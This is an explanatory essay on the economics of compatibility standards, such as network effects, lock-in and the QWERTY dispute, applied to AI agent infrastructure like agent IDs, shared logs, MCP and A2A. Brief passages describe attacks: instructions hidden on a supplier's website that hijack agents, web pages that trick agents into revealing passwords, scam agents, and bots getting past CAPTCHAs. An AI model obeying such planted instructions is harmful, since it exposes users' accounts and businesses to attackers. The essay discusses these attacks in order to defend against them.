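# The economics of open compatibility standards and AI agent infrastructure

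## What are compatibility standards, and why would AI agents need them?

A compatibility standard is a set of technical rules that lets products from different makers work together. Examples include standard thread sizes for nuts and bolts and the communication protocols that all internet devices share. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how such standards spread, who benefits from them and why a market sometimes settles on a poor one. Their models are now relevant to AI agents, which are programs, mostly based on language models, that plan and carry out tasks such as booking, buying and writing code with little supervision.

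Suppose a user asks her agent to book a table for four at eight on Friday, and the restaurant has its own agent that takes reservations. Different companies built the two agents without designing them to work together. Her agent has to find the restaurant's, and both have to interpret the details of the booking, including one guest's nut allergy, the same way. The restaurant will want to know who is responsible for her agent before it accepts the booking, since an agent can book forty tables as easily as one. If the allergy is lost between the two agents, someone will need to check what each one sent and received. A programmer could arrange all of this for one diner and one restaurant, but making it work for all of them requires rules that every agent follows.

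### Why compatible products are worth more

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists the gains from compatibility standards. People can exchange information and combine parts from several makers, firms can specialise in one part, and newcomers can enter the market at lower cost.

Much of the gain comes from network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use compatible products. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguished a direct form from an indirect one. Telephones show the direct form, since each household that joins is one more that the others can call. Personal computers show the indirect form, since buyers benefit from other owners through the additional software that companies write for a more widely used machine. Restaurant bookings mostly follow the indirect form. A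 diner gains nothing directly from another diner's agent, which may even compete for the same table, but more diners' agents give more restaurants a reason to connect.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product. Here *r* is what the product is worth to that buyer without a network, *y* is the number of users the buyer expects the network to have, and *v*(*y*) is the value the network adds, which rises with *y* at a decreasing rate. Compatibility increases *y* by combining separate networks. If five incompatible booking systems have 20,000 users each, *y* is 20,000 for each system. If the systems become compatible, *y* rises to 100,000 for each, even with no new users. To illustrate the effect, suppose *v*(*y*) is a tenth of the square root of *y*, an invented function with the right shape. Compatibility then raises the network's value to each buyer from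 about 14 to about 32.

An installed base consists of the users and equipment already committed to a technology, such as Windows computers and the people who know how to use them. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that a large installed base matters because it offers new buyers more network benefits now and leads them to expect more sales in the future. A switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to move to another technology. One of Klemperer's examples is closing an account at one bank and opening one at another. A restaurant that has written its reservation software around one protocol also faces switching costs if it moves to a different one. A large installed base can keep an industry on an old standard when a better one is available, a problem that Farrell and Saloner (1986) analysed as "excess inertia" in *Installed Base and Compatibility*.

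### Infrastructure outside the agent

Much research on making AI agents safe and useful focuses on changing the agent itself, for instance by training it to follow instructions. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that this will not be enough. They say agents also need "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside an agent that shape its dealings with people, services and other agents. They compare this to road safety, which relies on driver training but also on traffic lights and roundabouts that affect everyone who passes. They describe nine kinds of agent infrastructure, grouped under three functions.

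| Function | What it does | Kinds of infrastructure | In the restaurant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Ties actions and other facts to a particular agent, its user or another party | Identity binding (linking an agent to a legal person), certification, agent IDs | The restaurant learns that a real person stands behind the booking |
| Interaction | Shapes how agents deal with others | Agent channels (separate routes for agent traffic), oversight layers (someone can stop an action), inter-agent communication, commitment devices (such as escrow) | The agents agree on the time, the party and the allergy, perhaps with a deposit |
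| Response | Detects and remedies harmful actions | Incident reporting, rollbacks (undoing an action) | The diner reports the missed allergy, or the restaurant voids forty false bookings |

### Agent IDs

An agent ID is an identifier for a particular running agent, linked to facts about it such as who is accountable for it. The idea comes from *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which describes an ID as a container for a unique string and a set of attributes. The string identifies an instance, which is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history. The paper assigns IDs to instances rather than models because two copies of the same model can behave quite differently if different users instruct them or an attacker hijacks one. In its simplest scheme, the string is a system identifier and an instance identifier separated by a colon. The paper suggests three attributes: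 a system card (a document that describes the system), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that started this one or that it started.

Links between an agent and its sub-agents matter in one scenario from Chan and colleagues. A user sets up an agent to run telephone scams. The agent starts sub-agents, perhaps at several providers, and each sub-agent places calls through a telephone company. If the company stores each caller's ID with the record of the call, the police can follow the links from a sub-agent back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might also trace the user through IP addresses, but with more time and effort.

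The credentials that services issue today do less than an agent ID would. An access key identifies a customer to only one service, so a restaurant that revokes a misbehaving agent's key protects only itself. An agent ID doesn't have to reveal the diner's name. Chan and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when needed.

An ID is also useful only if it is hard to fake. Someone could alter it in transit, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections guard against alteration, and digital signatures guard against forgery. *IDs for AI Systems* points to existing standards for binding a label to a piece of content as a way to guard against IDs being attached to the wrong agent. Even a genuine ID can contain outdated information. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had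 released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card.

### Shared logs

The logging idea comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which several of the same researchers wrote a few months earlier. In that paper, an activity log records some of an agent's inputs and outputs, such as the user's request, the agent's tool calls and the results. The deployer, meaning the company that runs the agent for its users, can in principle log everything the agent does, while a service such as the restaurant can log only what reaches it.

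An agent's log can record anything from an occasional summary to every action. More detail helps investigators, but it costs more to store and reveals more about the user. A full log of an agent that handles a person's shopping, mail and banking is nearly a full log of that person. Chan and colleagues would therefore match the detail to the risk of the activity and give each reader only the access the task requires, which may be limited to totals or to records without names.

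Frameworks for building agents already log some actions. The *Visibility* paper predicts that investigators will combine logs from different companies, for example to model how a fault spreads from one agent to the next, but this is slow if every company uses its own layout. A shared format would presumably include fields for the time, the ID of the agent on each side, the message or tool call, and the result. With both records in that format, the restaurant and the diner could quickly see whether her agent never sent the nut allergy or the restaurant's agent dropped it. The 2025 catalogue has no separate heading for logging. The closest topic is incident reporting, where one open question is what information a report could feasibly include.

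### MCP and A2A

Working standards for communication already exist. The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to standardise how AI applications connect to outside tools and data. A service presents its functions, data and prompt templates in a fixed format, and any application that follows the protocol can use them. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to standardise how agents from different makers find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent first publishes an "agent card" listing what it can do and how to reach it. The diner's agent and the restaurant's agent could communicate over A2A, and the restaurant's agent could use MCP to check the table plan.

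Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the protocol as a single replacement for fragmented integrations. If ten applications must each connect separately to fifty tools, they need 500 custom connections. With a common protocol, each of the sixty applications and tools implements it once. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes the same problem between agents, where handing over work previously required new code for every pair of frameworks, or 190 pairs for twenty frameworks. An early version of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, so a restaurant's agent can offer a table at eight o'clock without revealing who else has booked.

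A messaging protocol does not settle who can be trusted. The Model Context Protocol specification requires an application to get the user's consent before it calls a tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this, so the duty falls on the application's developers. The term "agent card" also has two meanings. The A2A card, as the project describes it, resembles an entry in a trade directory, while *Visibility into AI Agents* uses the term for a much fuller document that might include test results, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people behind the agent.

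### What has to be in place first

An ID that no service checks, or a log that no investigator can read, is of little use. Chan and colleagues made a similar point about IDs in 2025, writing that an agent ID is useful only if other parties can recognise it, just as a communication protocol is useful only if both sides can use it. They contrast these with oversight layers and rollbacks, which help with a malfunctioning agent even if few actors adopt them. The claim about logs extends their argument and is somewhat weaker, because a company can learn a good deal from a log that only its own staff can read. An outside investigator with records from two or three companies has more difficulty.

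The claim requires only that others recognise the ID, which they can do even if the rules are unpublished and they have no say in them. A proprietary ID scheme run by one large company would meet the condition if every restaurant's software checked it. Whether the standard must also be open is a separate question, and people use "open" for at least three different properties.

### Three things that "open" can mean

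A standard is common to all if everyone who needs to deal with one another uses it, free to implement if anyone may read its rules and build a product on them, and jointly governed if outsiders help decide changes to it. The term "open standard", in its plain sense, means only that anyone may read and implement the standard.

Farrell and Simcoe note that all sides in a conflict over standards claim to support open ones. Users tend to use "open" to mean that rival platforms can access the same applications and content, because they want sellers to keep competing for their business. Platform owners mean that outsiders may supply add-ons, with access to the technology but no control over it. Standards professionals call a technology open once an accredited standards body has endorsed it, and open-source advocates mean free access to the code. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols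 Tech Tree* defines an open protocol as a shared language that lets software projects interoperate or compete. This definition is the closest to common usage, but it doesn't address who decides on changes.

The right to implement a standard doesn't give a company a say in how it changes, and the changes can be substantial. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the 28 July 2026 version of MCP removed protocol-level sessions, so each request now carries details that the two sides used to settle once at the start. This makes large services easier to run, but it creates work for anyone whose software relied on the old sessions.

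A standard can have some of these three properties without the others. The American telephone network was in common use long before outsiders could freely attach equipment to it. Farrell and Simcoe credit the Hush-a-Phone case of 1956 and the regulator's later Carterfone decision with opening it to independent makers of modems, fax machines and answering machines. MCP was free to implement from its release, but it came from a single company and moved only in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), the Linux Foundation body that now also hosts A2A. A committee that included every interested party could publish an ID scheme that was free to use, and there might still be no restaurant that checks it.

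## When does a market fail to adopt a better standard?

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that whether an industry can get stuck on an inferior standard depends on what its firms know about each other. If all the firms want to switch and know this about each other, they switch. If each firm knows only its own preferences, they may all keep the old standard even though switching would bring a net gain. This is called excess inertia, and the opposite mistake, switching at a net loss, is called excess momentum.

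### When every firm knows that the others would gain

Suppose five firms use an old standard and decide one after another, in public, whether to switch to a new one. Each would do best if all five switched, but would lose by switching alone. If the first four have switched, the fifth will too, since otherwise it would be the only firm left on the old standard. If the first three have switched, the fourth will switch because it knows the fifth will follow. By the same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, the first firm switches because it can foresee the other four doing the same.

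Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, find the argument fairly convincing for two groups of users but much less so for many groups. Every firm has to see all the earlier choices, know what the others want and trust them to reason correctly, and in practice people don't reason reliably through long chains. A firm that would lose heavily if it moved first and no one followed shouldn't count on the result, and the result fails if firms don't count on it. Farrell and Klemperer have more confidence in large adopters, because when a big firm moves, the others may gain by following it whatever the rest do.

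### When each firm knows only its own interest

Farrell and Saloner then assumed that each firm knows only its own eagerness to switch. The most eager firms switch first, others switch only if another firm already has, and the least eager never switch.

Two companies can fail to switch to a better standard even when both want to, as this example with invented numbers shows. Both companies make reservation software that uses an old booking protocol. Each company's eagerness to switch, *i*, is known only to that company and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither switches, each gets 0. If both switch, each gets 2*i* − 1, based on its own *i*. If only one switches, it gets 2*i* − 1.8, because its customers can no longer deal with the other company's customers, and the other company gets −0.3. In round one, each company decides whether to switch. In round two, a company that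 held back can follow.

Once its rival has switched, a company gets 2*i* − 1 if it follows and −0.3 if it stays, so it follows if *i* exceeds 0.35. It is better off with both companies switching than with neither switching if *i* exceeds 0.5.

A company starts if its eagerness exceeds a threshold *s*, at which starting and waiting have the same expected payoff. A company that starts has a 65% chance of being joined by its rival, since that is the chance that the rival's eagerness exceeds 0.35. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.65(2*i* − 1) + 0.35(2*i* − 1.8), or 2*i* − 1.28. A company that waits gets 2*i* − 1 if its rival starts and nothing otherwise. The rival starts with probability 1 − *s*, so waiting is worth (1 − *s*)(2*i* − 1). Setting the two payoffs equal at *i* = *s* gives 2*s*² − *s* − 0.28 = 0, so *s* = 0.7.

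| Eagerness | What the company does | Gains from a joint switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Never switches | No |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | Follows, but would rather that neither moved | No |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Follows gladly, but won't start | Yes |
| Above 0.7 | Starts | Yes |

Both companies gain from a joint switch in 25% of cases (0.5 × 0.5). In 4% of all cases (0.2 × 0.2), both fall between 0.5 and 0.7, so both want the switch but neither starts it. For example, two companies at 0.65 would each gain 0.3 from a joint switch. Each has an expected payoff of 0.02 from starting and 0.09 from waiting for the other to start, so both wait and gain nothing.

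The same uncertainty also leads to switches that leave the two companies worse off together than if neither had switched. This happens in 21% of cases, when one company switches and the other, whose eagerness is below 0.35, does not follow.

### What a straw vote changes

If both companies can say before round one whether they want a joint switch, neither has a reason to lie. Lying could only help bring about a switch the company doesn't want or hinder one it does. If both say yes, both switch, and the 4% disappears.

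If they disagree, the eager company learns that its rival's eagerness is below 0.5. Only 30% of such rivals would follow, compared with the 65% it could expect before. Starting is now worth 2*i* − 1.56, so the threshold for starting rises from 0.7 to 0.78.

| Outcome | Without a vote | With a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Both would gain, neither moves | 4% | 0% |
| One would gain and the other lose, with a net gain, but neither moves | 4% | 7.8% |
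| One switches alone, at a net loss | 21% | 15.4% |

Talk helps two companies that both want the new standard, because only doubt about each other held them back. When they disagree, talk can prevent a switch that doubt would have allowed. An eager company unsure of its rival might switch first in the hope that the rival is willing, and a lukewarm rival would then follow rather than stay behind. If the rival honestly says no beforehand, the eager company loses much of that hope. A payment from the eager company to the reluctant one could still bring about the switch, but a straw vote doesn't include one. More generally, Farrell and Klemperer note that nonbinding talk works less well the more the parties' interests conflict.

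With these numbers, the vote still raises the companies' combined payoff on average, mostly because it prevents some of the lone switches. With other numbers, the result could differ.

### When users arrive over time

In the two-company example, a follower can catch up almost at once. Farrell and Saloner dropped that assumption in their 1986 paper. In their main model, existing users stay with the old technology, and a new one has to build its network from later customers. The earliest of those customers bear most of the losses from temporary incompatibility.

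Lai (2009), in *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"*, works through a version in which each additional user adds the same amount to a technology's value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one user arrives each year, makes a permanent choice and discounts future benefits at 10% a year. The old technology is worth 20 a year to each user regardless of how many others use it, which is 200 in present value. The new one is worth 8 a year plus 1 for each user it has, and it starts with none. The first arrival picks the old technology because the new one would be worth only about 180 to her, even if everyone after her joined. If she and everyone after her had chosen the new technology, it would have been worth about 200 to someone arriving two years later, the same as the old one, and 280 to someone arriving ten years later. But because she doesn't join, the next arrival faces the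 same choice and also picks the old technology, as does everyone after that.

Excess momentum can occur with other numbers. Suppose the old technology has 20 users and is worth 10 a year plus 1 for each user. A newcomer can expect about 400 from it if it keeps growing. A new technology appears that is worth a flat 41 a year, or 410 in total. The newcomer chooses it for the extra 10, and everyone after her chooses it too. But someone arriving ten years later would have got about 500 from the old network if it had kept growing, instead of 410. Each of the 20 existing users also loses about 100 because the network stops growing. Farrell and Saloner call this installed base "stranded", and the newcomer has no reason to consider these users' losses.

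A large installed base doesn't always make a market too slow to switch. Farrell and Klemperer describe a simple case in which one group is committed to the old technology and a later group coordinates well among its members. If the later group makes a mistake, it can only be to switch too readily, because it ignores what the first group loses.

Farrell and Saloner's other 1986 model has no newcomers. Two existing users get chances to switch at random times, as they might when equipment wears out. Whoever switches first is alone on the new technology for a while, leaving the other alone on the old one. In Lai's account, users are too reluctant to go first if the one who switches suffers more in the meantime, and too ready if the one who stays suffers more, because each weighs only its own loss. Farrell and Saloner later compared reluctant users to penguins that want to dive for fish but fear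 that the first one in is the most exposed to predators.

Because the first few adopters matter so much, a seller can change the outcome by announcing a technology before it is ready. Some customers wait for it, so the new network starts larger and the old one stops growing in the meantime. In the 1986 model, an early announcement can lead to the success of a technology that would otherwise certainly fail, even if that technology leaves users as a whole worse off. Farrell and Klemperer cite a case in which an announcement held back a rival product. Dranove and Gandal found that news of DIVX, a competing video disc format, delayed the adoption of DVDs.

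An incumbent can also keep out a better standard by cutting its price until its network is so large that a customer would rather be the last to join it than the first to join the challenger's. It can then raise the price again, and the challenger will not return even if re-entry costs nothing. Lai notes that the incumbent may never have to sell below cost, so a legal test based on prices below average variable cost could miss the tactic. Farrell and Saloner found that announcements and price cuts can each help or harm users overall.

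### The QWERTY dispute

These models show that a market can stay with an inferior standard, but not how often this happens or how large the losses are. The most famous evidence on those questions has been the typewriter keyboard.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were introducing designs with no typebars to jam. One rival layout, the Ideal, had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly towards QWERTY.

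David's explanation starts in the late 1880s, when touch typing arrived and typists first learned it on QWERTY machines. A typist's skill and an employer's machine had to match, so QWERTY typists and QWERTY machines each became more useful as the other became more common. Retraining a typist was expensive and changing a keyboard was cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. A small early lead could grow until the whole industry shared one layout. As evidence that the industry had settled on the wrong layout, David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to those experiments, faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

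Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed this evidence and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. *Typing Errors* (1996), their article for the magazine *Reason*, repeats the details. In the Navy's experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards became 75% faster, and 18 retrained on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the Navy compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. Dvorak owned the keyboard's patent and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. Earle Strong, who later tested the keyboards himself, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment.

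Strong's test for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s favored QWERTY instead. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on a Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who received extra training on QWERTY. The groups were small, but other results that Liebowitz and Margolis cite also suggest little difference between the keyboards. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training, and studies of hand and finger motion found differences of a few percentage points.

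Liebowitz and Margolis also challenged the popular story that QWERTY owed its success to one typing contest in Cincinnati in 1888. They found evidence in newspapers of the time that QWERTY had faced real competition in many contests and speed demonstrations, some with record claims for a rival machine, the Caligraph.

*The Fable of the Keys* is convincing about the Navy study, and without that study David has little evidence that QWERTY caused a large loss. David did not concede, and he titled a later reply *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism*. The conclusion of *The Fable of the Keys* goes slightly beyond its evidence, since a few percentage points are still a gain, though a small one compared with weeks of retraining. Experienced typists might sensibly have stayed with QWERTY even if compatibility with others had been worth nothing to them.

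*Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that QWERTY was about as close to optimal as its designers could have managed in 1873. But the problem it solved was temporary, so a layout that was sensible then could still have become a poor one later.

### If QWERTY was good enough

If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, economists lose their favourite example of excess inertia, but Farrell and Saloner's reasoning doesn't depend on it. Anyone applying their models to another standard would still have to show that the alternative is better and that adopting it first is a disadvantage.

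Farrell and Klemperer think the QWERTY keyboard is still a useful example, because new typists have no old habits to unlearn. Suppose QWERTY slows typing by 5% and a typist spends a fifth of her working time typing. A better layout would then be worth about 1% of her pay, and if she learns QWERTY anyway, compatibility must be worth at least that much to her. That value is surprisingly high, since most typists use their own keyboard or their employer's, and computer keyboards are easy to reprogram. The calculation assumes that QWERTY is slower, which Liebowitz and Margolis question. Farrell and Klemperer answer that many people believe the Dvorak layout is better and still don't use it.

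Liebowitz and Margolis also object that the models leave out people who can profit by replacing an inferior standard, for instance by offering training courses. In a separate essay, they argue that ownership and contracts can often deal with network effects. The owner of a better technology could subsidise its first users and earn the money back from later ones. Farrell and Klemperer accept that this sometimes works but doubt that owners can target the subsidies accurately enough. The subsidies also require an owner who can collect from later users, and a standard that anyone may implement for free often has no such owner.

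Laboratory experiments haven't settled the matter either. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose repeatedly between two platforms. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), they report that their subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty runs. Heggedal and Helland (2012) reproduced this result, but it disappeared when they raised some of the payoffs that players receive only when they are out of equilibrium, even though the change didn't alter which outcome was best or which was least risky.

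Markets that were slow to settle on any standard may be better evidence than keyboards, because they don't require proof that the winning design was the wrong one. The fax machine dates from 1843, but according to Rohlfs's history, cited by Farrell and Klemperer, incompatible systems held it back for over a century, until the industry agreed on a common standard in the late 1970s. The state of electronics must also explain part of that delay. AM stereo radio is a clearer example. Several broadly comparable standards competed in the United States, and the regulator declined to choose among them. Radio stations avoided explicit coordination for fear of antitrust law, and adoption was slow.

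## Which parts of agent infrastructure need a common standard, and will they get one?

Messaging protocols, agent IDs and shared logs work better when everyone uses the same standard for them, but companies have different reasons to adopt each. A protocol brings its adopters business. An ID mostly helps the other party to a transaction, and a shared log format mostly helps whoever investigates after something goes wrong.

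In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan expects private companies to build most agent infrastructure unprompted. Customers prefer agents they can control, so developers have a strong incentive to offer spending limits, previews and undo functions. Customers also want agents that can complete tasks on other companies' websites, and those companies want to admit shoppers while keeping out spam.

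The incentive is weaker for systems that protect the economy as a whole. If several companies use the same agent to manage their stock, an attacker could hijack all of them with one set of instructions hidden on a supplier's website. Pooled monitoring data might reveal the attack early, but few customers would choose an agent because its maker contributes to the pool. Chan points out that finance got comparable protections only after crises. The US securities regulator standardised trading halts after the 1987 crash, and the council that watches for risks across the financial system was set up after the 2008 crisis.

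Chan doesn't analyze protocols, IDs and logs separately. Farrell and Saloner's models of adoption can be applied to each, though the results are inferences from the models, not findings of either source.

### Protocols

Developers on both sides of a transaction pay to implement a protocol, and they gain only when their agents can do business with each other. A restaurant that supports A2A, for example, gets no bookings through it until diners' agents support it too. But the two sides' interests mostly coincide, which makes coordination easy in Farrell and Saloner's models. When large companies announce that they will back a protocol, each learns what the others want, as it would from a straw vote.

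Chan and colleagues expect network effects to favour protocols whose creators already have a network, such as the large enterprises that Google recruited for A2A, so a smaller developer with a better protocol could lose. The market will therefore probably supply a common protocol, though not necessarily the best one. In his GovAI analysis, Chan adds that companies might later reduce compatibility to keep users on their own platforms, but he had seen no evidence of this when he wrote.

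### Agent IDs

The company that deploys an agent pays to attach an ID, and the agent's user gives up some privacy. Chan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could use leaked records of an ID's activity to identify valuable targets. Most of the benefit goes to a business that deals with the agent, such as a restaurant, which can refuse an agent with a bad record or find out who is responsible for it.

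Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents make 100 bookings a week at a restaurant. Five are false and cost the restaurant $60 each, while the other 95 earn it $40 each. If requiring an ID stops all the false bookings, the restaurant saves $300. But if only a fifth of honest agents carry an ID, it also turns away 76 good bookings worth $3,040. The restaurant gains from the requirement only if more than about 92% of honest agents carry IDs, and deployers have little reason to add them until restaurants ask. If 20 of the 100 bookings were false, the threshold would fall to about 63%, so a wave of fraud could lead restaurants to require IDs when the usual level of fraud would not.

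Instead of either accepting or refusing agents without an ID, a restaurant can ask them for a deposit. An agent with an ID then gets better terms even if few others have one. This works less well for services that also deal with ordinary software. As Chan and colleagues note, such software has no IDs, so a service can't simply turn away every program that lacks one.

Big platforms can overcome this problem because they control one side of the market. They already check the identity of drivers and couriers, and millions of people use a Google account to sign in to other services. The danger is that each platform will accept only its own IDs, which Chan and colleagues compare to a restaurant's inability to transfer its Yelp profile to Google. IDs may therefore become widespread without a common standard.

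### Logs

A company gains from logging its own agents even if no one else does, because its engineers need the records to find faults. It gains much less from using the same format as its competitors. It would have to pay to convert its logs, while the benefit would go to outside investigators and sometimes to customers with complaints against it. Chan and colleagues see a similar conflict in incident reporting, where a report can help a company improve its product but also damage its reputation. They suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, to encourage companies to share what they learn, and think accountability will probably require some government intervention.

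By this reasoning, shared logs are the component that companies are least likely to standardise without outside pressure. A large customer that buys agents from several suppliers and wants to read all their logs in one place can apply that pressure by requiring a common format in its contracts.

### Where the work on IDs and logs stands

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, the initiative aims to help industry develop standards, to foster open-source protocols, and to advance research on authenticating and identifying agents.

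Earlier that month, NIST had published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes adapting existing standards instead of inventing a new ID. The candidates include OAuth, which lets a program act for a user within set limits and which MCP already relies on; SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs; and SCIM, which could create and revoke agents' identities across several systems.

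The proposed project covers agents inside an organisation, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first, so it wouldn't help a restaurant that receives a booking from a stranger's agent. Booth and colleagues were still asking basic questions about logs, such as how to record an agent's actions and intent so that others can verify the record and no one can alter it.

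*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November, reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as still planned. In the meantime, NIST has published guidance, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Another NIST post, which draws on the public comments, says many of the difficulties have troubled identity systems for decades.

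Other bodies are working on parts of the problem. A group at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published a white paper on AI and digital identity in October 2025, according to the foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026). Chan thinks the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium are well placed to standardise agent infrastructure, since much of it will extend protocols they already maintain.

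### Can agents translate instead?

The case for common standards depends on incompatible systems being expensive to connect. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that they no longer are. Economists call a device or program that translates between incompatible systems a converter. Programmers used to write a converter for each pair of systems and repair it whenever either one changed. A language model can read the descriptions of two formats, work out which fields correspond and write the conversion code, which can then run without the model.

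If a company offers no programming interface, an agent can still use its website as a person would. Marro and Torr report that agents' success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for humans. They conclude that a platform gains little from keeping its systems closed, because agents can use the same pages as its human users.

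In Katz and Shapiro's terms, a good converter enlarges every network without anyone having to switch. Restaurants would then have less reason to wait for one protocol to win, so excess inertia would matter less.

Marro and Torr concede several risks. A model translating between two systems can match fields that don't correspond or miss ones that do, and no one may notice. If a booking has ten details and the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, about one booking in ten contains an error, which could involve something as serious as a nut allergy. Reusing tested code helps, but a small change to either system can break it. Malicious web pages can also trick agents into revealing passwords. Many sites prohibit automated access in their terms of service, and some actively obstruct it. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, sends suspected AI crawlers through a maze of decoy pages.

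Translation may also move lock-in to another company. Marro and Torr, citing Agranat and Gal, note that an agent provider with enough users gains bargaining power over the services its agents visit. A diner who no longer depends on one booking site may come to depend on one agent. The agent's maker could favour restaurants that pay it, and she might never see the others.

More basically, a translator can change the form of a statement but can't make it trustworthy. If a restaurant has never heard of the organisation that issued an ID, it learns little from a perfect translation of that ID. A digital signature matches only the exact data the issuer signed, not a translation of it, so the restaurant must either check the original or trust the translator. Agents from different makers could use different ID formats, but the restaurant would still need some issuers it recognises and a way to check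 their signatures.

Better translation may even increase the need for IDs, because dishonest agents can use the same skills as honest ones to get into closed platforms. Marro and Torr mention AkiraBot, a program that posted AI-written spam on over 80,000 websites and got past the puzzles meant to stop bots. They also call for agent IDs, signed documents that list an agent's permissions, and open protocols through which agents can find one another. They argue convincingly that translation removes much of the need for a single standard for data formats, but agents would still need common rules about whom to trust.

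An agent can probably convert one company's log into another's format, so a common log format matters less than it did. A common standard for what to record still matters, because an agent can't recover a message that neither company recorded.

### How secure internet standards spread

If common rules about trust remain necessary, the history of the internet suggests they could take decades to spread. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) examines four standards that worked technically long before most of the internet used them.

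| Standard | What it does | How far it has spread |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts traffic between a browser and a website | In 2017, 17 years after publication, half of the most popular sites still used unencrypted HTTP by default |
| IPv6 | Replaces an older system of internet addresses | About 50% of users, 28 years after publication |
| DNSSEC | Lets computers verify the directory that links domain names to addresses | Under 10%, 21 years after its introduction |
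| RPKI | Helps networks verify claims about where to send internet traffic | Reached 50% coverage only recently |

IPv6 was mainly meant to provide more addresses, so it is better evidence of slow adoption than of neglected security. RPKI addresses a weakness in internet routing that Chan and colleagues illustrate with an accident in 2008. A Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube domestically sent out false routing information and took the site down worldwide. Even after that, networks were slow to adopt RPKI.

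HTTPS spread slowly because certificates cost money and were hard to install, and site owners lost little by going without them. The main exception was payments, where the card industry required encryption. Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread. A service called Let's Encrypt made certificates cheaper and simpler to get, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. They don't estimate how much each change contributed.

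They suggest equivalents for agents. Developers could offer free, automatic scanning and certification of MCP servers, the programs that make tools available to agents. The official MCP software could warn users by default when an agent connects to an unverified server. Large companies or government agencies could require verification for critical servers. None of these measures can work until the protocol defines the secure option, and Bucknall and colleagues say it still doesn't define many important security features.

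Agent IDs may be harder to spread than HTTPS was. A website that adopted HTTPS protected its visitors at once, because their browsers already supported it. With DNSSEC, which has spread the least of the four, domain owners have to sign their entries and other computers have to check the signatures. Agent IDs likewise need action from both deployers and services. Free tools would lower the cost of issuing an ID, but someone would also have to get services to check it.

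MCP shows how an old method can stay in use after a standard replaces it. In March 2025, MCP added an optional way for applications to get permission to use restricted servers. It relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which an application registers with a server when it first connects. Many server developers lacked the expertise to set this up safely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 96.6% of the tested servers had a flaw in their registration. The November 2025 version moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working. This lets developers put off the change, and Bucknall and colleagues expect such migrations to get harder as MCP grows.

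### What governments could require

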